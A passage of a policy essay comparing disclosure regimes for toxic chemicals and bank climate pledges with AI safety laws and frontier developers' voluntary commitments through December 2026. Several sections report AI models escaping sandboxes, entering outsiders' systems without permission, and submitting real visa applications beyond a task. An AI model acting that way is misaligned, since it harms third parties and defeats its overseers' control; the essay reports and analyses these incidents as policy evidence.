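Some of the fall came from changes in reporting rather than lower releases. Companies could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and could choose the method. One study that Graham and Miller cite examined the waste that companies reported between 1991 and 1994, and attributed half of the reductions to changes in reporting. A plant might, for example, stop counting an activity as recycling and call it part of the production process, which it did not have to report. That study covers only a few years, so it would be wrong to halve the 46% figure.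 Some reporting changes also raised reported releases. When paper mills adopted new estimating methods in 1994, some mills' reported methanol releases rose tenfold.

The inventory also counted pounds without adjusting for how toxic each chemical was. A company could move down the rankings by replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one that was just as harmful. Total toxic waste, most of which companies recycle or treat rather than release, rose 5% between 1991 and 1999. But manufacturing output rose 48%, so waste per unit of output fell by almost 30%.

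### How investors and polluters responded

James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA first published the figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in the same industries.

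In *Toxics Release Information* (1998), Madhu Khanna and colleagues studied chemical companies over several years. They found that after investors marked down their shares, the companies released less waste at their own plants but sent more to other sites, and the total hardly changed.

Better evidence that disclosure can reduce pollution comes from Britain, which in 2013 made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021), Benedikt Downar and colleagues compared these companies with others in Europe, before and after the rule. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others', and their gross margins did not change significantly.

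Changes in reporting are an unlikely explanation, because the emissions data came from the EU's carbon trading scheme, in which outside verifiers check each plant's figures. But this also means that every company in the study already needed a permit for each tonne it emitted. The British rule therefore shows that disclosure can strengthen an existing limit, but not whether it can lead to a new one.

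### Whether limits followed the toxics figures

Binding limits followed the American inventory. Between 1970 and 1990, the EPA regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 listed 189 and required the agency to set standards for the industries that emitted them. Graham and Miller think the inventory's large early totals contributed to this change.

The law had other causes too. Congress had argued about acid rain and smog for a decade, President George H. W. Bush had promised a clean air bill, and Bhopal had frightened people before anyone published release figures. The inventory probably strengthened one part of a law that Congress might have passed anyway. Air releases fell by 61% between 1988 and 1999, partly because of the new limits in the 1990 law, so disclosure doesn't deserve all the credit it usually gets.

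The government also extended the inventory. In 1995 the EPA added almost 300 chemicals, and in 1998 mines and power stations had to report for the first time. The next year, 108 metal mines reported 4 billion pounds of releases, compared with 2.3 billion from about 20,700 factories, so the original rule had left out the largest source. But industry groups repeatedly defeated proposals to make companies report the chemicals they used as well as those they released, citing paperwork and trade secrets. This demand was more threatening because publishing use figures would have put pressure on companies to stop relying on dangerous chemicals at all.

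The inventory has lasted almost forty years. The EPA reports that total releases fell by another 21% between 2013 and 2022, mostly because metal mines disposed of less on land.

### From climate reports to net-zero banking

Banks contribute to climate change mainly by financing companies that burn or sell fossil fuels. In 2017 a task force of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, published a standard set of climate disclosures for companies to make. Banks also worked on ways to calculate their financed emissions, which are each borrower's emissions multiplied by the bank's share of that borrower's funding. A bank had to know its financed emissions before it could set a target for reducing them, so the first two steps of the strategy seemed to be working.

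Banks adopted the target in 2021, when they set up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with the United Nations. According to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*, members promised to reach net zero by 2050, removing as much carbon from the air as they and their borrowers put into it. They also promised to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

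Most of this cost little at first, since 2050 was almost thirty years away. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found in *Business as Usual* (2024) that banks with net-zero commitments did not reduce lending to the high-emission industries they had targeted any more than other banks did. Their borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets of their own.

The alliance belonged to a larger coalition of financial firms, which required its members to meet the criteria of Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that set minimum standards for net-zero pledges. In June 2022 Race to Zero tightened those criteria to require members to help phase out fossil fuels whose carbon emissions are not captured. The campaign's guidance also ruled out support for new coal projects.

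That September the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America were among the banks considering leaving. They feared being sued for failing to meet rules that an outside body could tighten after they had signed up. An agreement among banks to refuse money to coal companies might also break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding. Race to Zero softened its wording, and in October the coalition stopped requiring its members to follow the criteria.

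### Why the banks left

The banks stayed in the alliance for two more years. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and by 7 January the other five of the six largest American banks had left too. ESG Dive (2025) reports that the departures then spread to Canada and beyond. Insurance Journal (2025) links the departures to allegations by some American lawmakers that belonging to the alliance breached antitrust rules.

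Comparing the dates helps to separate the effect of the alliance's terms from that of political pressure.

| Date | Alliance's terms | Pressure from American politicians | Banks' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Stricter, through Race to Zero | Moderate | Several threaten to leave |
| October 2022 | Looser, as the criteria become optional | 19 state attorneys general investigate six banks | Large banks stay |
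| March 2024 | Somewhat stricter, covering bonds and shares that banks help to sell | Continuing | Large banks stay |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | No change | Much stronger after the election | Six largest American banks leave |
| April 2025 | Looser, with more flexibility on temperature goals | Strong | HSBC, Barclays and others leave that summer |

Politics explains the timing of the banks' departures much better than strict terms do. If strict terms had been the main reason, the banks should have left in 2022 or 2024, and the concession of April 2025 should have kept the rest. Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports that the April guidance gave banks more flexibility, yet the departures continued.

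The two causes are partly connected, though. The antitrust allegation was about competitors following common rules, so stricter rules would have made it more serious. Some banks may also have welcomed an excuse to leave before their 2030 targets began to cost them money. And each bank was safer leaving with the others than alone, as were the eight British restaurant companies that gave up the chicken commitment together.

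The campaign for strict terms had already failed in 2022, when the banks' threat to leave was enough to make the coalition give up the new criteria. The election then ended the weaker agreement that remained. UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted the alliance, announced on 27 August 2025 that members would vote on ending the membership system. They voted to end it, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Any bank can still use its guidance on setting targets, which returns the industry to something close to voluntary disclosure.

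### The laws in California and New York

AI safety campaigners in the United States did not start by demanding disclosure. In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September 2025 he signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), SB 53 lost some of its safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies.

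Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 and said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. This is strong evidence that meeting the demand required little change from those companies.

New York weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after the governor had signed it. Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the versions.

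| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, under another name | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
| Time limit for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
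| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

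The final RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, requires a developer to write a framework describing how it handles ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it reduces the danger. The Act does not set the level of danger at which a developer must act or specify which safeguards it must use. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty, but it can rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

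These rules give companies an incentive to promise less. A developer that writes twenty precise commitments gives prosecutors twenty chances to catch it breaking one, so it would be much safer writing two vague ones. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen saw this danger in punishing aspirational talk.

### Anthropic's second framework

When SB 53 passed, Anthropic already had a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it could have used to comply with the law. Instead it wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and published it on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

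The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, objects to this arrangement in Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She describes Anthropic's legal document as much thinner than its voluntary one because it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. This leaves Anthropic legally bound only to vague commitments. She expects the rest of the industry to follow if the company with the strongest safety reputation treats the law this way.

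Anthropic says its compliance framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them, largely builds on practices it has followed for years. It says its separate voluntary policy sets out what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

This has some merit. A company that accepts penalties for breaking its most ambitious promises takes a risk that less careful competitors avoid, and it might respond by cutting the promises. Keeping them in a separate document could protect them, but it did not do so for long. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

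Filing the voluntary policy under SB 53 would probably not have saved that commitment either, because the law allows a company to weaken its framework if it explains why. On this point, the separate document mattered less than Gallagher suggests. The larger problem is that neither state sets a minimum standard for frameworks.

Neither state requires anyone outside the company to check that it follows its framework. A month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards for any such model in case it acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Outside analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear, but no independent body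 could settle the dispute before the release.

Even a successful prosecution might not change much. Gallagher cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, less than half an hour of revenue would cover California's maximum penalty for one violation.

### The case for leaving the standards open

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, thinks SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball believes the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so the people who build it should lead. AEI similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

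The EU's detailed rules for enriched cages, which campaigners are still trying to undo, give this argument some support. A law requiring AI developers to run today's safety tests could entrench those tests in the same way. Companies might build departments around passing them and then resist anything better.

But Ball's argument about who should write the standards does not imply that each company should write its own. Gallagher agrees that legislators are probably the wrong people to write them, and points to financial accounting. An independent board of experts, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that American companies follow. The board can revise a rule without waiting for Congress, and no company can exempt itself by rewriting the rule. No such board exists for AI, and setting one up would take time.

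### The demands that followed, and the threat from Washington

Legislators in both states have already asked for more. In May 2026 the New York senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would have the state's regulator set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028 (New York State Senate, 2026). Another of his bills provides for rules on outside verification (New York State Senate), which would restore part of what the March amendments removed.

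California has passed two further laws, according to Moses. One creates a system of government-approved auditors, and the other requires anyone who audits AI to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor. On 18 September 2026 Newsom also ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors based inside the companies, and emergency shutdown. So a second demand followed the first within a year, but as of mid-November California did not require models to meet a safety standard before release.

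These efforts could all fail if Congress overrides the states. Gallagher reports that the White House urged Congress to do so in March 2026 and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

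Later federal proposals were stricter. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create national rules for the largest developers, including independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

In September, senators were discussing an even tougher draft bill. Stan (2026), citing a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, explains that it would require developers to aim to prevent catastrophes when designing models, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The draft would also override state laws. Negotiators had not published a text, and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

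If Congress passed the Senate version, a costly constraint would have followed the first disclosure law very quickly. The state laws might have helped, because companies that face different rules in different states have a reason to accept a single national one, as American egg producers did in 2011. But the egg deal failed in Congress. A weak federal law that overrode the states would also leave campaigners with less than they have now. Cooley points out that the state laws remain in force until Congress or a court acts.

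### Why figures led further than promises

The toxics inventory gave Congress a total more than thirty times the estimate that industry had dismissed as paranoia. Anyone could understand it and see which plants contributed most. An AI developer's framework, by contrast, is mostly prose. Each company defines its own danger levels and chooses its own tests, so a ranking of frameworks depends on the judgement of whoever compiles it, and a company with a low grade can dispute the method.

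Reports of serious incidents would be easier to compare, but New York will keep them confidential. From 2028 its regulator will publish a yearly summary that combines incidents from different companies without naming the companies. Withholding the names may encourage honest reporting, but it also prevents anyone from making the kind of list that chemical executives were anxious to get off.

In New York, disclosure replaced a constraint. The original act banned unreasonably risky releases, while the final one requires developers to publish documents instead. Campaigners might not have saved the ban by refusing the compromise, because Hochul could have vetoed the whole bill, as Newsom had done with SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

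Disclosure had an intermediate effect in banking. It gave banks a way to set targets, but no government turned those targets into limits on lending, and banks could give up their membership when it became a burden. Chemical plants, by contrast, were required to report to the toxics inventory.

The AI laws share that advantage, and New York's regulator can also consider new reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. It could ask every developer for the same few figures, such as how many days outside testers had with each model before its release. Companies would probably resist this more than they resisted publishing a framework, because outsiders could use the figures to rank them.

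## What AI developers have promised since 2023

Frontier AI developers had already voluntarily promised most of what the state laws now require of them. The promises began in July 2023, and companies have since strengthened some and weakened others. A new promise can be looser than the one before it, or stricter and so harder to keep. It can also just cover more companies or more dangers without being hard for any company to keep.

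### Eight pledges at the White House

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to help outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, research the social risks, and apply AI to problems such as disease. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

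These commitments were easy to make because they had no deadlines or penalties, and the promises about particular models covered only future models more powerful than those already on sale.

Four months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, had published an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but none did. The reciprocity that Cialdini described, in which people who refuse a large request then agree to a smaller one, would not apply to the pledges, because the government asked for them and had never asked for a pause. The letter may still have helped by alarming the public and the officials who negotiated them.

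In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories using only what the companies had made public. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have security measures it has not disclosed, but outsiders cannot tell it from one that has done nothing, so they cannot hold either to the promise.

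### The first promises to stop

Anthropic made a much stricter promise two months later. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would put a matching set of safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and it required much better protection against misuse and theft.

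Under this design, Anthropic would have to pause training or delay release if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards, until it caught up. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition. Like the egg pledges, this promise cost little when Anthropic made it but could have become very expensive later.

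Anthropic (2026) later gave four hopes as its reasons for the policy. The policy would force Anthropic's own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It would encourage competitors to adopt similar policies. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments would be helping to provide the most demanding safeguards by the time they became necessary. The last three hopes are a form of the stepping-stone claim that one company's promise leads to rules for everyone.

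OpenAI followed Anthropic in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk remained high after safeguards, and to stop developing one whose risk remained critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, was less definite. Google said that if a model neared a danger level before the safeguards were ready, it would either pause further work or take additional precautions. Both frameworks were stricter than the White House pledges, though Google's was weaker than Anthropic's.

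### Seoul and the missed deadline

That same month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below that level.

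The Seoul text was wider and stricter on paper. Companies that had never promised to stop, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, now did so, and the text made no exception for what competitors might do. But each company defined intolerable risk for itself, and nobody could penalise a company that chose a lax definition or published nothing.

In 2025 the Midas Project's online scorecard, the Seoul Tracker, compared what each signatory had published with what it had promised. Several had missed the deadline, and some of the published documents left out things the companies had agreed to include. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025, or 60% of the twenty that had signed by then. That is close to the 64% of cage-free egg pledges that companies had fulfilled by their deadlines, although writing a document is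 far easier than replacing a supply of eggs.

### More dangers and more exceptions in 2025

The deadline did produce a burst of new frameworks. In its framework, for example, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. Companies also added to their lists of dangers. In September 2025, Google added models that could manipulate people on a large scale and models that might interfere with operators' attempts to shut them down.

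At the same time, the three developers with the oldest frameworks made their safeguards depend partly on what their competitors did. Anthropic was the first. Its revised policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In February 2025 Google said its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if doing so would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm.

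These competitor-contingent conditions give the least willing company the veto that Poynton warned about in the palm oil talks. There is a reasonable argument for them. If one company releases a model that can help design a weapon, a second company protects almost nobody by holding back an equally capable model. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the competitor it considers least careful.

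The EU offered companies another voluntary commitment that July, a code of practice for meeting their duties under its AI Act. Most large developers signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The code was stricter than a company's own framework in that it described how to comply with a binding law, which applied to Meta even though it hadn't signed.

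### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy was first seriously tested in May 2025, when the company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards and released the model with them in place. Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes because the need to comply had pushed it to build better classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons.

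Just over a week before the release, however, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the access and skill to steal a model. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, but it also loosened the standard just before it was due to apply. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In February 2026, nine months after reaching ASL-3, it acknowledged that its higher levels were still "largely undefined".

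That acknowledgement came with version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, which removed the commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. According to Billy Perrigo's report in *TIME*, Anthropic now says it would delay development if it considered itself the leader of the AI race and also judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. So Anthropic has not promised a delay if it considers itself level with its competitors or just behind one. Its announcement explains the new structure at length but does not mention a pause.

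The revised policy separates the safeguards Anthropic will pursue whatever others do from the measures the whole industry would need to take to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures without promising to take them alone. Version 3.0 also added three procedures.

1. **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** Anthropic publishes goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy and grades its own progress. It calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments".
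2. **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months it describes how dangerous its models could be, what protects against this, and where its protections fall short of what it recommends for the industry.
3. **Outside review.** In certain circumstances, experts without major conflicts of interest will see a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and publicly assess Anthropic's reasoning. The company's models at the time did not yet require this, though it was running trials.

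Version 3.0 therefore required more reporting but had weaker rules about when to stop. When Anthropic discloses a gap in a Risk Report, outsiders learn more than they did from the old policy, but the report doesn't oblige Anthropic to close the gap before it trains the next model.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, the US government had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth over safety. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report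 that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. It says it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, since an openly weakened pledge is easier to criticise than one made meaningless by loose definitions. Anthropic has revised the policy again since February.

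### Whether hard thresholds did more harm than good

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, had promoted if-then commitments before he joined the company. He defended version 3.0 on the grounds that hard thresholds had distorted people's judgement. If deciding that a model is dangerous would force the company to stop, and the evidence is unclear, everyone involved has a strong reason to decide that the model falls just short of the threshold or that the existing safeguards are just good enough. Without such a threshold, a company can admit that it doesn't know how dangerous its model is. Staff may also spend their time meeting the letter of an old rule when another precaution would reduce the risk more.

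The narrowing of the ASL-3 standard in 2025 is a plausible example of the problem Karnofsky describes. But it can also support keeping the threshold and having an outside body decide whether a model has crossed it, if companies bend thresholds that become inconvenient. Removing the threshold ends the distortion only because it also removes the consequence of crossing it, which gave the company a reason to bend the threshold.

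Critics mainly complain that Anthropic broke a promise. People had taken jobs at the company, praised it and argued for trusting it partly because it had said it would stop if it had to. Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a reason to trust Anthropic's future promises less. Anthropic did not break its own procedure, because the policy had always allowed for revision, but a commitment that the company can cancel shortly before it becomes hard to keep was never much of a constraint.

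Critics can also point out that the reasons were foreseeable. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that governments might do little. A promise to pause matters only when competitors are still moving, because a developer gives up little by pausing at any other time. Anthropic's answer, given to *TIME* by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, is that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while others were racing ahead.

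Chris Painter of METR was more sympathetic but gloomier. He told *TIME* he took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that, without thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

In Seoul, Anthropic signed a commitment not to develop a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the level it defines as intolerable, and the text made no exception for a company that wasn't leading the race. Anthropic can say that it still sets its own levels, but the most natural reading is that the later document permits what the Seoul commitment ruled out.

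### Disputed releases at OpenAI, Google and xAI

Most disputes about whether a developer has kept its promises concern documentation. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and didn't need one. It used a similar defence the following year in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In both cases OpenAI decided what its promise covered when it already had an interest in the answer.

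A more serious dispute followed in 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed that the model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier, according to a New York Times investigation cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The plaintiffs in a class action over the breach argue that the model's acting autonomously does not excuse OpenAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Their lawsuit relies on computer crime law, which binds OpenAI regardless of its framework.

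Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. That August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still leave the public uninformed while people are using it.

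xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published only a draft framework for the Paris deadline. The draft applied to future models that the company had not begun developing. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months and then missed its own date, as The Midas Project pointed out. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. In August it published both a finished framework and a model card.

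Public criticism may have gotten some of these documents published sooner, but there is less evidence that it changed any decision about whether to release a model. None of the three companies withdrew its model because of the missing report.

### What graders found in the frameworks

Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best practice among its peers on each criterion.

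Matching helped the chicken campaigners because Aramark, the first company to sign, had accepted a demanding standard. In a race to the top among AI developers, matching the best of one another's commitments would bring each company only to about half of what Stelling and colleagues think a good framework needs. Someone would have to introduce the rest, which includes some of the most demanding commitments. Companies generally had not put a number on how much risk they would accept, or said which capabilities would make them pause development.

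A developer could fairly object that the score depends on treating AI like aviation, when nobody can yet calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe as engineers calculate the chance of an engine failure. That objection is harder to make to the criterion about pausing, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both once described conditions under which they would stop.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The index found that companies had weakened their pledges to pause. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it was likely to give this heavy weight, but the companies' own documents support the finding.

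### The White House accord

The Trump administration's first steps left companies to decide whether to release a model. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window for national security agencies to examine new models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the agencies gained no power to approve or block a launch.

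Models from several companies then broke out of their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering outsiders' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2023 but did not sign the accord. The signatories agreed to establish four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

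1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

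The accord contained no dates and created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Deutscher, the six companies already followed several of its practices, so complying with much of it required little change. Its provisions for the auditor and the board committee went further than the 2023 White House pledges, which promised outside testing of models but not an outside check on a company's own controls. The accord did not call for delaying or withholding any model.

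The signatories disagreed with some of their supporters about what the commitment had achieved. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by then the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start, and the commitment's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers this kind of self-regulation largely a positive step. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, and Duball quotes him as saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk.

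Amodei's signature is at least consistent with version 3.0. Anthropic had argued in February that stopping alone would not be useful and that only joint action would work. In September it met with most of its main American competitors and the president, and the agreement they reached contained no joint commitment to slow down.

### An order to report incidents

Within two weeks the government went further, after another disclosure by Anthropic. One of the company's test models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It did this once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October.

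The next day the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported the directive. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls it a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over the companies.

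It is unclear how much power the directive has. The task force described reporting as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). When the task force first met formally, on 15 October, it still had to design a reporting system for companies. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The next day, the government published a set of voluntary practices for responding to incidents.

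The task force's leaders also softened their tone. In October they warned companies that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility would not be tolerated. A month later they recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage companies to disclose, as Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. Easing liability may well produce more reports, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet. The recommendation also suggests that the task force did not expect an order alone to be enough.

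The directive is therefore stricter than the accord only if the government can enforce it. Otherwise, it is just a request. Anthropic had disclosed the visa applications before anyone required it to, so its case doesn't show whether the directive would work on a company that preferred to hide an incident.

### The Paris Call and the December deadlines

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google, Meta and the American government did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to outside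 auditors in September, and for them the Call was broader than that commitment but no stronger.

The White House accord gained dates on 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories again. The list of signatories now names SpaceX instead of xAI, because xAI has been part of SpaceX since February. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes what each company agreed to do.

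| Task | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for building technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

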